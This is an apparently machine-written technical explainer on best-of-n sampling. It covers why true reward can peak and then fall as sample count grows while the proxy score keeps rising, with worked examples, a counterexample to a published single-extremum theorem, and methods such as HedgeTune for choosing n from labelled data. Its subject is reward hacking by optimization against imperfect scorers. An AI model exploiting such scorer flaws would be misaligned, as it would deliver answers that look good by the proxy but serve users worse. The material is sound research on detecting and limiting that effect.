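# Choosing the sample count in best-of-n sampling when true reward eventually declines

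## Best-of-n sampling, proxy scores and the first observed declines

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. For each prompt, the user draws n answers independently from the model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. The term "reference model" refers to the unmodified model that generates the answers. Some papers call the method reranking or rejection sampling, though in statistics rejection sampling is a different procedure.

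As n grows, the quality of the returned answer often rises, levels off and then falls, while its score keeps rising. The decline is possible because real scores measure quality imperfectly. If the score measured quality exactly, extra candidates would never lower quality on average, and the compute they require would be the only reason to limit n.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score used to select a candidate. The true reward, called the gold reward in many papers, is the quality the user wants. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a "verifier", a language model that takes a math problem and a proposed solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. In one of their test problems, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff's share is 80 dollars.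 Among the candidates from a model with 6 billion parameters, the solution with the highest verifier score put Jeff's share at 400 dollars. The verifier score is the proxy reward. Checking the answer against 80 gives the true reward, which is 0 here on a scale where a correct answer scores 1.

Requests for advice or a summary have no single correct answer to check against, so developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that annotators prefer A to B is modeled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores have meaning under this formula, but that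 is enough for best-of-n, which uses only their order. The data is the weak point, because annotators disagree with one another and their comparisons cover a small part of what a language model can write.

### The winner's curse

Even a scorer without systematic bias tends to overrate the answer it scores highest. The same happens in auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate, which wins, is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) make the general point in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

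If every candidate has a true reward of 0 and the scorer adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 0.85 among 3 candidates, 1.54 among 10, and 2.51 among 100. The selected answer's true reward stays at 0, so this selection bias widens the gap between score and true reward without lowering true reward. True reward falls only if the answers at the top of the proxy ranking are worse on average than those slightly further down.

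### Where the selected answer sits in the ranking

Reward models use arbitrary units, so it is easier to work with ranks. The proxy quantile u of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers that score below it: an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Leaving ties aside, a single random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. All n candidates fall below a given u with probability u^n, and differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile:

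n u^(n−1), with mean n/(n+1).

The mean is also the chance that the selected answer outscores one fresh draw from the reference model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this win rate is at most n/(n+1).

| n | Mean quantile | Chance that the selected answer is in the top 5% | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5% | 0 |
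| 10 | 0.909 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 99.4% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | over 99.9% | 10.00 |

The density is the same for an excellent scorer and a useless one because it describes only the selected answer's position in the proxy ranking. Weighting the average true reward of answers at each quantile u by n u^(n−1) and integrating over u gives the true-reward curve f(n), which is the expected true reward of the selected answer at sample count n. The peak count is the n at which f(n) is highest. By n = 100, nearly all the weight lies in the top 5% of the ranking, so the scorer's reliability on the other 95% hardly matters.

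### Distance from the reference model

The last column of the table gives the usual measure of how far selection has moved the answers away from the reference model. This is the KL divergence, the average over selected answers of the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the reference model. For best-of-n the standard formula is

log n − (n−1)/n,

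with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. Many papers used it as an exact value. Beirami's group showed that in general it is only an upper bound, and their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and grows without limit.

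*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact. No two answers may share a score, the set of possible answers must be infinite, and the scores must have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so it fails the second condition, but the error can be tiny. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n−1) times the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is a good approximation for long free-text solutions but not for yes-or-no questions.

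### Regret, reward-model error and coverage

KL divergence measures how far best-of-n sampling shifts the output distribution from the base model's, whether the shift helps or hurts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use other quantities, defined separately for each prompt, to state guarantees about true reward.

Regret is the expected true reward of a chosen comparison policy (another way of producing answers) minus that of best-of-n. If the comparison policy is right 80% of the time and best-of-n is right 72% of the time, the regret is 0.08.

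Reward-model error, written epsilon, is the root-mean-square gap between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers. Two scorers with the same error can affect best-of-n very differently. A scorer that rates every answer 0.1 too high has an error of 0.1 but leaves the ranking unchanged. The error is also 0.1 for a scorer that is perfect on 99 answers in 100 and too high by 1 on the remaining one, but a pool of 100 candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer.

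Coverage, written C, measures how well the reference model's answers include those of the comparison policy. It is the comparison policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, averaged over answers drawn from the comparison policy. If the comparison policy always gives the same answer and the reference model gives that answer once in 50 draws on average, C is 50. C is 1 when the two policies are identical, and a larger C means worse coverage.

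### Maths verifiers, 2021

An early report of a decline comes from the verifier study by Cobbe and colleagues. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and kept about 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions for each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those marks. When the verifier chose among 100 candidates per test problem, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

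They then varied the number of candidates for the smaller model. Performance improved up to 400 candidates per problem, then started to decrease. They plotted the decrease but did not state its size in the text. They suggested that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. These are wrong solutions that happen to earn high scores, not deliberate attacks, and sampling more candidates turns up more of them.

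This is weak evidence for any particular sample count. The figure of 400 comes from one verifier, at one model size and on one dataset, and that verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem before it had to rank several times as many. With about 1,000 test problems, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, so a small drop could be partly noise. Most of the experiments used 100 candidates, which captured most of the gain with modest compute.

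### Synthetic gold rewards, 2022

A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They noted that researchers had often seen it but rarely measured it, because human labels are expensive. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They ran best-of-n with each proxy on answers from a GPT-3 model of 1.2 billion parameters and recorded the gold score of the selected answers. This design gives a true-reward figure for every answer, at any n, without further human work.

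The experiments first went up to n = 1,000 and later to n = 60,000. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. The paper shows the size of the fall only in graphs, and it depends heavily on the proxy. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter answering model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team also fitted a simple curve to the averages, which can be used to find a best n.

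Their results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrate individual cases. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
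| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10 the method returns the right answer, and at n = 100 it returns nonsense with a much higher proxy reward. The gold score then recovers, and the pothole ends up with a higher gold score than the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions do not follow the clean trend of the averages. The last row also shows a weakness of the design, because few people would call a pothole the better answer and the gold reward is itself the output of a model. If the proxy and gold models share some mistakes, the measured decline will understate the real one. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

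Declines may matter even when n is not enormous. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the same year, reports that reinforcement learning (which retrains the model to raise its proxy reward) could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to drop, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to get that far. But the 10-nat figure probably doesn't carry over to best-of-n, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it.

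### After 2022

Later work found the same pattern. Huang and colleagues saw GSM8K accuracy rise and then drop as n increased for several reference models. Khalaf and colleagues treat this rise and decline as the characteristic pattern in practice and call the turning point the hacking threshold. The problem was still being researched in 2026, when *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* built on the 2022 measurements and defined overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

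A user who suspects such a decline can keep best-of-n and try to set n near the count where true reward peaks. This usually requires some answers with true-reward labels, because the proxy reward keeps rising after true reward starts to fall. Alternatively, the user can change the selection rule so that it doesn't depend only on the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues tried a version of this in 2021, letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Letting the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 candidates, and letting about 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

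## Why true reward can rise and then fall as n grows

Whether extra candidates help depends on how true reward changes along the proxy ranking. For one fixed prompt, let r(u) be the average true reward of the reference model's answers at proxy quantile u. If true reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, r(0.9) is the share of correct solutions among answers at the 90% mark of the ranking. If the proxy ranks answers perfectly, r(u) never falls, and if the proxy is useless, r(u) is flat.

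Written with r(u), the true-reward curve is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At n = 1, f(n) is the plain average of r. As n grows, the weight moves toward u = 1, and if r is continuous there, f(n) approaches r(1). A scorer can therefore be accurate on almost every answer the model writes and still make best-of-n fail when n is large.

### A worked example

Suppose true reward equals u up to u = 0.95 and then falls linearly to 0 at u = 1. The scorer orders the bottom 95% of answers correctly and the top 5% backwards.

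On the falling stretch r(u) = 19(1 − u), because true reward drops by 0.95 over a width of 0.05. Integrating the two stretches separately gives

- n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1) from the bottom 95%, and
- 19 × [1/(n+1) − 0.95^n + n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1)] from the top 5%.

Since 19 = 20 × 0.95, the sum simplifies to

f(n) = (19 − 20 × 0.95^(n+1)) / (n+1).

| n | Mean proxy quantile | Chance that the selected answer is in the top 5% | True reward f(n) |
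|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5% | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 10% | 0.618 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 26% | 0.719 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 56% | 0.626 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 80% | 0.473 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 96% | 0.281 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 0.019 |

True reward peaks at n = 6. From n = 31 on, best-of-n does worse than returning a single random answer, although the average proxy quantile keeps rising.

True reward peaks at u = 0.95, and n = 19 gives a mean quantile of exactly 0.95, yet the expected true reward f(19) is only 0.592. The selected answer's quantile varies from pool to pool, and true reward falls 19 times as steeply above 0.95 as it rises below. Overshooting 0.95 therefore lowers true reward far more than falling short by the same amount, so the best n gives a mean quantile below 0.95. Even at n = 6, the expected true reward is well below the 0.95 that an answer at the peak would receive. No choice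 of n closes that gap, because best-of-n always selects the highest quantile in the pool, even when it is above 0.95.

Khalaf and colleagues built nearly the same situation from real model outputs. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt from TL;DR, a summarization dataset, using Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. A second model of the same size supplied the proxy scores. They set true reward equal to the proxy score for most answers. Within a top slice of scores, whose width they varied, they made true reward fall linearly as the proxy score rose. The expected true reward of the selected answer rose with n and then declined. Because they built the reversal into the true reward, the experiment confirms the arithmetic on a real set of scores but does not show how often real proxies rank the top answers in reverse order.

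### What one more candidate changes

The selected answer lies above quantile u with probability 1 − u^n. Integrating by parts turns the formula for f into r(0) + ∫ r'(u)(1 − u^n) du, where r'(u) is the slope of r. Subtracting this expression at n from the same expression at n + 1 leaves

f(n+1) − f(n) = ∫ r'(u) u^n (1 − u) du.

The factor u^n (1 − u) is the probability that the first n candidates are all below u and the new one is above it. When the new candidate outscores the old best, true reward changes by however much r rises or falls between the two.

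In the running example, going from 5 candidates to 6 gains 0.0228 from the rising stretch of r and loses 0.0201 from the falling stretch. Going from 6 to 7 gains only 0.0168 and loses 0.0194. The gain shrinks quickly because a seventh candidate seldom improves much on the best of six ordinary answers, while the loss hardly changes because the seventh candidate is as likely as the first to land in the bad 5%.

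The same comparison shows how the peak count depends on the size of the bad region. Let t be the share of answers at the top that the scorer orders backwards, with true reward again falling in a straight line to 0. For n well below 1/t, each extra candidate adds about 1/n² to expected true reward and subtracts about t/2, so the peak lies near the square root of 2/t. Replacing 0.95 with 1 − t in the formula for f gives exact values.

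| Share ordered backwards | Peak count | True reward at the peak | First n worse than one random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.619 | 15 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.719 | 31 |
| 1% | 14 | 0.866 | 159 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 0.956 | 1,593 |

If the scorer's bad region were one hundredth the size, n could grow only about ten times as large before true reward started to fall. These counts assume that the top answers are worthless. If true reward instead stayed at 0.95 above u = 0.95, f would keep rising toward 0.95 as n grew. A scorer that does not distinguish good answers from excellent ones therefore wastes samples at large n but does not lower true reward.

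By the formula, f(2) − f(1) equals twice the covariance between true reward and proxy quantile over the reference model's answers. A second candidate therefore raises expected true reward exactly when the two are positively correlated. Because this correlation covers the whole ranking, it can be high even when expected true reward is very low at n = 64.

### The single-extremum theorem

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that covers any family of selection rules with a single adjustable parameter, if the family meets two conditions. Under the theorem, f is either monotone (only rising or only falling) or has exactly one interior extremum, which can be a peak or a trough.

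The main condition is a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that raising the parameter must multiply the probability of higher-ranked answers by a larger factor than that of lower-ranked ones. Best-of-n satisfies it because increasing the number of candidates from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the density at u by (n₂/n₁) u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u. Going from 1 candidate to 10 multiplies the density by about 0.02 at u = 0.5, by 6.3 at u = 0.95 and by 10 at u = 1.

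The second condition is that the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter is continuous and increases with u. Best-of-n satisfies it because this derivative is 1/n + ln u.

True reward only has to be bounded and non-negative. Adding a constant to r shifts f by that constant without changing its shape, so the theorem covers any bounded true reward, no matter how many times r rises and falls.

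The proof starts from the slope of f, treating n as a continuous quantity. This slope equals the average of

r(u) × (1/n + ln u)

over the selected answer's quantile u. The second factor is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Since r is never negative, the product changes sign at most once as u increases. Khalaf and colleagues then invoke Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem. Take a fixed function of u that changes sign once and average it over each distribution in a family with a monotone likelihood ratio. Karlin's theorem guarantees that the average changes sign at most once as the parameter increases. They conclude that the slope of f changes sign at most once, which would leave f with at most one turning point.

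### Four regimes

The paper derives four possible shapes for f from the theorem and the slopes of r at the two ends of the ranking. The last column lists simple functions that fit each case.

| Regime | Slope of r at u = 0 | Slope of r at u = 1 | An r(u) with this behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | u |
| Reward hacking: f rises, then falls | positive | negative | The running example |
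| "Reward grokking": f falls, then rises | negative | positive | 1 minus the running example |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | 1 − u |

The third regime mirrors the second, with true reward falling before it rises. If we replace the true reward in the running example with 1 minus its value, f starts at 0.525, falls to 0.281 at n = 6 and reaches 0.719 at n = 64. Someone who tested only up to a dozen candidates would conclude that the scorer was harmful.

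Monotonic improvement is one of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues' theorem permits, so best-of-n doesn't cause a decline by itself. True reward must also fall near the top of the proxy ranking, which can only be determined from data about the particular scorer. The theorem is therefore weaker than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and their NeurIPS 2025 abstract similarly calls the rise and decline an inevitable property of a broad class of methods.

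The same regimes appear in graphs of true reward against KL divergence. The divergence formula for best-of-n increases with n, so switching axes rescales the curve horizontally without adding or removing a peak.

### A curve with two turning points

The proof has a gap at the step that uses Karlin's theorem, which covers one function averaged over many distributions. The function that the proof averages, r(u) × (1/n + ln u), changes with n, so each distribution has its own function. Its sign change moves from u = 0.368 at n = 1 to 0.905 at n = 10 and 0.990 at n = 100.

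A direct calculation shows that the gap matters. Let

r(u) = u − 0.5u^100 + 0.1u^10000.

This true reward stays between 0 and 1 and is smooth, so it meets every condition in the theorem. It rises to about 0.95 near u = 0.96, falls to about 0.52 near u = 0.9997, then climbs to 0.6 at the very top. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n+k), which gives

f(n) = n/(n+1) − 0.5n/(n+100) + 0.1n/(n+10000).

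| n | f(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 |
| 15 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 0.741 |
| 1,000 | 0.554 |
| 2,700 | 0.539 |
| 10,000 | 0.555 |
| 100,000 | 0.591 |

The curve peaks at n = 15, falls until about n = 2,700 and then climbs toward 0.6. It has two interior extrema, so the theorem as stated is false. The regime table also misclassifies this case as monotonic improvement because the slope of r is positive at both ends (1 at u = 0 and 951 at u = 1), but f falls by more than a third from its peak.

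The argument above comes from the June 2025 preprint. In their NeurIPS slides, Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim informally, stating that expected true reward has at most one extremum for any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose high-scoring answers as its parameter increases. They don't restrict how true reward varies with the score, so the claim still covers this example.

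### When a single peak does follow

If r rises up to some quantile m and falls afterwards, then once an extra candidate lowers true reward, every later one does too. Going from n to n + 1 candidates changes true reward by ∫ r'(u) u^n (1 − u) du. Dividing this by m^n keeps its sign and changes the weight on r'(u) to (u/m)^n (1 − u). As n grows, this weight shrinks for every u below m, where r' is positive, and grows for every u above m, where r' is negative. The divided integral can therefore only decrease, so once it is negative it stays negative.

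So f has at most one peak if r has only one. In that case f must also eventually decline, because at large n nearly all the weight u^n (1 − u) lies above m. The running example satisfies this condition, so its only peak is at n = 6.

Karlin's theorem applies to this formula because r'(u)(1 − u) doesn't contain n, and u^n satisfies the stronger positivity condition needed for functions with several sign changes. The theorem implies that f can't have more turning points than r. In the counterexample, both r and f turn twice.

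How much this matters depends on how often real scorers mislead lower down but recover at the extreme top. In the counterexample, the recovery occurs in the top 0.03% of answers, and someone who never drew more than 1,000 candidates would see only an ordinary single peak. In Gao and colleagues' riddle about something full of holes, gold reward dipped and then recovered at several thousand samples, but a handful of selected answers to one question are too few to establish the shape of an expected value. A second turning point is more of a concern for automatic tuning that looks for the n where the slope of f is zero, because the slope is zero at troughs as well as peaks.

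### The regime table starts at n = 0

The regime table has a second problem, which affects small n. Its left-hand column relies on the slope of r at u = 0, the bottom of the ranking. That slope determines the direction of f only when nearly all the weight, n u^(n−1), lies near u = 0, which happens as n approaches 0. But the smallest possible sample count is n = 1, where every quantile has equal weight, so the whole of r determines whether a second candidate helps.

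Suppose that, for some scorer, true reward r equals u up to 0.1 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at u = 1. This scorer orders only the worst tenth of answers correctly. The slope of r is positive at the bottom and negative at the top, so according to the table, true reward should rise and then fall as n grows. But the formula gives 0.050 at n = 1 and 0.037 at n = 2. Its peak is at about n = 0.7, below the smallest possible sample count, so true reward only falls as n increases from 1.

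For a user, true reward falls as soon as n exceeds 1, so the best policy is to return one random answer. The covariance test correctly predicts this, since true reward and proxy quantile are negatively correlated and a second candidate therefore lowers expected true reward.

The right-hand column is more reliable. At large n the weight gathers near u = 1, and the slope there determines whether f eventually rises or falls. However, the slope doesn't determine how large n must be before that happens. In the two-turn example, the slope near u = 1 is positive, but f keeps falling until n is about 2,700.

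### One prompt and the average over prompts

Everything so far concerns a single prompt. Best-of-n compares candidates only with other answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own r(u), true-reward curve and sample count at which true reward peaks. Published curves usually average over many prompts.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward and labeled the comparisons used to train much smaller proxy models. The training sets had 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% label noise, and the researchers repeated each training run with four random seeds. Where true reward rose and then fell, they could find the n that gave the highest expected true reward. For a proxy that conflicted with true reward throughout,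 the best choice was the reference model's own answers. In their slides, they extend the tests to MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam-style questions, and report reward hacking even with 8-billion-parameter proxies.

A peak in such a curve gives the best single n for the whole collection, but that n can be far from the best n for any one prompt. For example, suppose that 10% of prompts follow the running example and that the scorer ranks answers perfectly on the other 90%, where r(u) = u and the true reward is n/(n+1).

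| n | Misleading prompts (10%) | Well-scored prompts (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 6 | 0.719 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| 32 | 0.464 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| 64 | 0.281 | 0.985 | 0.914 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.999 | 0.901 |

Average true reward peaks at n = 32, more than five times the n at which the misleading prompts peak. At n = 32, the misleading prompts already do slightly worse than a single random answer. Between n = 32 and n = 1,000, they lose nearly all their true reward, but the average drops by less than 0.02, which could easily be missed with a small test set.

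Offsetting errors across prompts can keep the average true reward constant. If half the prompts follow the running example and half follow its mirror image, the average is 0.5 at every n. A decline in the average proves that at least one prompt has declined, but individual prompts can also decline while the average is flat or rising.

Averaging over prompts can also create extra turning points. In one such case, half the prompts follow the running example and the other half have r(u) = u^10000, so only the answers with the very highest scores are good and f(n) = n/(n+10000). The first curve has one peak and the second always rises, but their average peaks at 0.360 for n = 6, falls to 0.043 near n = 456 and then climbs toward 0.5. The average follows the same integral as before, with r(u) replaced by its average over prompts at each quantile. That averaged r can have several peaks even when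 no single prompt's r does, so the curve a user measures can also have several peaks.

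## Estimating the best n from labelled samples

To find the peak count, a user needs a calibration set of answers, each with a proxy score and a true-reward label. The labels can come from an answer key, from people, or from a stronger judge that costs too much to run on every candidate. If a judge provides the labels, the method finds the n that maximizes the judge's score, so any systematic error in the judge carries over to the chosen n.

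A single pool of labelled samples can supply an estimate of the winner's average label for every n. Running best-of-n many times separately at n = 2, n = 4 and so on, then averaging the winners' labels at each n, wastes most of the labels.

### One pool for every n

Draw M answers to a prompt, label them all and sort them by proxy score. Any n answers picked at random from this pool are equivalent to n fresh candidates, and best-of-n would return the one with the highest score. The k-th lowest answer in the pool wins if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the k − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

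C(k−1, n−1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b exceeds a. Weighting each label by this probability and adding up gives an estimate of f(n) that is correct on average for every n up to M.

Here is the calculation for a pool of five answers in which the scorer overrates one bad answer.

| Rank by proxy score | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
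|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Estimated f(n) | | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The estimate peaks at n = 2. At n = 5 it equals the label of the top answer, and the pool contains no information about larger n.

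The standard estimate of pass@k, a measure used to test code-writing models, is a special case of the subset-weight estimate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of the M attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(M−c, k)/C(M, k). The subset weights give the same value when the scorer ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out this link in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*.

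For several prompts, the user repeats the calculation within each prompt and averages the results, without pooling raw scores across prompts.

### Why large n is expensive to measure

The top answer in the pool has weight n/M, and each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by roughly 1 − n/M. The top M/n answers have about 63% of the total weight, and the top 3M/n have about 95%. With 1,000 labelled answers and n = 100, the estimate depends mostly on the top 10 answers and almost entirely on the top 30.

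The effective number of labels is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. For M labels, it is approximately M(2n−1)/n². The table assumes 1,000 labelled answers to one prompt, each marked right or wrong, with about half right at every rank.

| n | Effective number of labels | Standard error of f(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.11 |

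Splitting the pool into ten separate groups of 100 would give only ten winners and a standard error of 0.16. The subset estimator does better, but the pool is still too small for a precise estimate. To reach a standard error of 0.02 at n = 100 on this prompt, a user would need about 31,000 answers. The user can score all of them but label only the top 940 or so, which carry 95% of the weight at n = 100. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, the missing labels can shift the estimate by at most 0.05. Smaller values of n put more weight further down the ranking, where a random sample of labels is enough.

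A small pool can also miss the decline in true reward altogether. With 20 labeled answers in the running example, there is a 36% chance that none comes from the misleading top 5%. The estimated curve then rises all the way to n = 20, where the true reward is 0.580, compared with 0.719 at n = 6.

Choosing the n with the highest estimated true reward reintroduces the winner's curse, so the estimate for that n tends to be too high. Measuring the true reward at that n again on separate prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

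### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, instead searches for the n at which the slope of f is zero. For best-of-n, it works as follows.

1. Collect answers with proxy scores and true rewards.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u within the pool, which gives a sampled version of r(u).
3. Treat n as a continuous number and set the derivative of f(n) to zero, which gives the condition ∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0.
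4. Replace the integral with a sum over the labeled answers and solve for n with a standard root-finding method, such as bisection or Newton's method.
5. Round the solution to the nearest integer.

In the running example, the condition reduces to e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.95, where x = −(n + 1) ln 0.95. The solution is n = 5.93, which rounds to the correct peak count of 6.

The calibration happens once, offline. Khalaf and colleagues say in their slides that it requires only a small set of paired proxy and true rewards and works with any model the user can sample from. The same approach can tune soft selection and Poisson-randomized counts, though each has its own zero-slope condition.

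For plain best-of-n, however, the root-finding step adds little. With the labels, one can compute the subset estimate at every n up to M and pick the n with the highest estimate. These estimates also show how flat the peak is. In the running example, any n from 4 to 9 gives a true reward within 0.017 of the maximum, so there is little reason to find the exact optimum.

Root-finding is also less reliable. HedgeTune assumes the single-extremum theorem holds, but it fails for some r(u). In the earlier counterexample, f has a maximum at n = 15 and a minimum near n = 2,700. Newton's method started at n = 1,000 moves to about 1,450, then to about 1,960, and converges to the minimum. Bisection between 1 and 10,000 cannot start, because f is rising at both ends.

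Even a correct calibration can go out of date if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a user tunes n on the earlier mixture, in which the scorer is misleading on 10% of prompts and perfect on the rest, and finds that the best single n is 32. If the scorer is later misleading on half the prompts, n = 32 gives an average true reward of 0.717, while n = 9 would give 0.801.

A new answering model can change the best n even more. Schweisthal and colleagues tested one reward model, OASST-RM-2.1, on the GSM8K math problems with answers from several language models. Going from 1 answer to 256 raised accuracy by 4.23 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B and lowered it by 1.50 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Every count they tried above 1 reduced Qwen's accuracy, so a count tuned on Gemma would have lowered accuracy after a switch to Qwen.

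### Khalaf and colleagues' experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first test HedgeTune on a curve with a known peak. The proxy reward is u, and the true reward r(u) is proportional to u^12 (1 − u), which makes f(n) proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). f(n) peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and the integers 12 and 13 tie exactly. They report that HedgeTune finds the true peak. The test checks the numerical method under ideal conditions, since r(u) is a smooth formula with no sampling noise.

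In the second test, they used the 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and deliberately reversed the order of those in the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of scores. (The text describes the models as Pythia-1.4B, but the checkpoint names in the appendix refer to a 1-billion-parameter version.) They tried values of n up to 1,000, with 300 bootstrap repetitions each, and measured success by the probability that the selected summary's true reward beat that of a random summary by at least 10%. HedgeTune located the values of n at which this probability peaked.

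They also report that with only the top 5% reversed, soft selection with a tuned parameter raised expected reward by 10% over best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. That comparison favors soft selection because best-of-n is probably past its peak by n = 50. In the running example, which has the same share of misordered answers, best-of-n gets 0.719 at n = 6 but only 0.344 at n = 50. A user with the labels to tune soft selection could also have used them to choose a smaller n. The test uses a single prompt, so it does not show whether a tuned n works on other prompts.

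The third test, the experiment on 800 AlpacaFarm prompts with AlpacaRM as the true reward, comes closer to real use. Its proxies have only 44 million parameters. The team did not use HedgeTune to choose the settings. They assumed that a developer would have preference data but no direct access to the true reward, and found good settings by ordinary hyperparameter search, trying values and keeping the best. The experiment therefore supports tuning in general more than it supports HedgeTune.

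The rise and fall was clearer when 25% of the training labels were wrong or when the proxy had less training data. With 25% label noise and either 20,000 or 80,000 training pairs, some curves instead fell or stayed flat at low and middle n, then jumped at high n. The team left these cases to future work. A search limited to small n would miss the later gain, while estimates at large n depend on only a handful of answers per prompt.

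Later tests used questions with answer keys, which make true-reward labels very easy to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues report in their slides that tuning also reduces reward hacking on math problems, MMLU Pro and GPQA. They show the results in charts but don't state the size of the gain.

### Fitting a curve

A user who cannot afford many labels at large n can assume a shape for the curve and fit it to a few measurements. Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggest one for best-of-n:

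gain in true reward over n = 1 = d(a − b d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The parabola peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The sample count n at the peak satisfies log n − (n−1)/n = d². If a/(2b) is 1.5, the KL divergence at the peak is 2.25 nats and n is about 25.

| a/(2b) | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Peak count |
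|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 147 |
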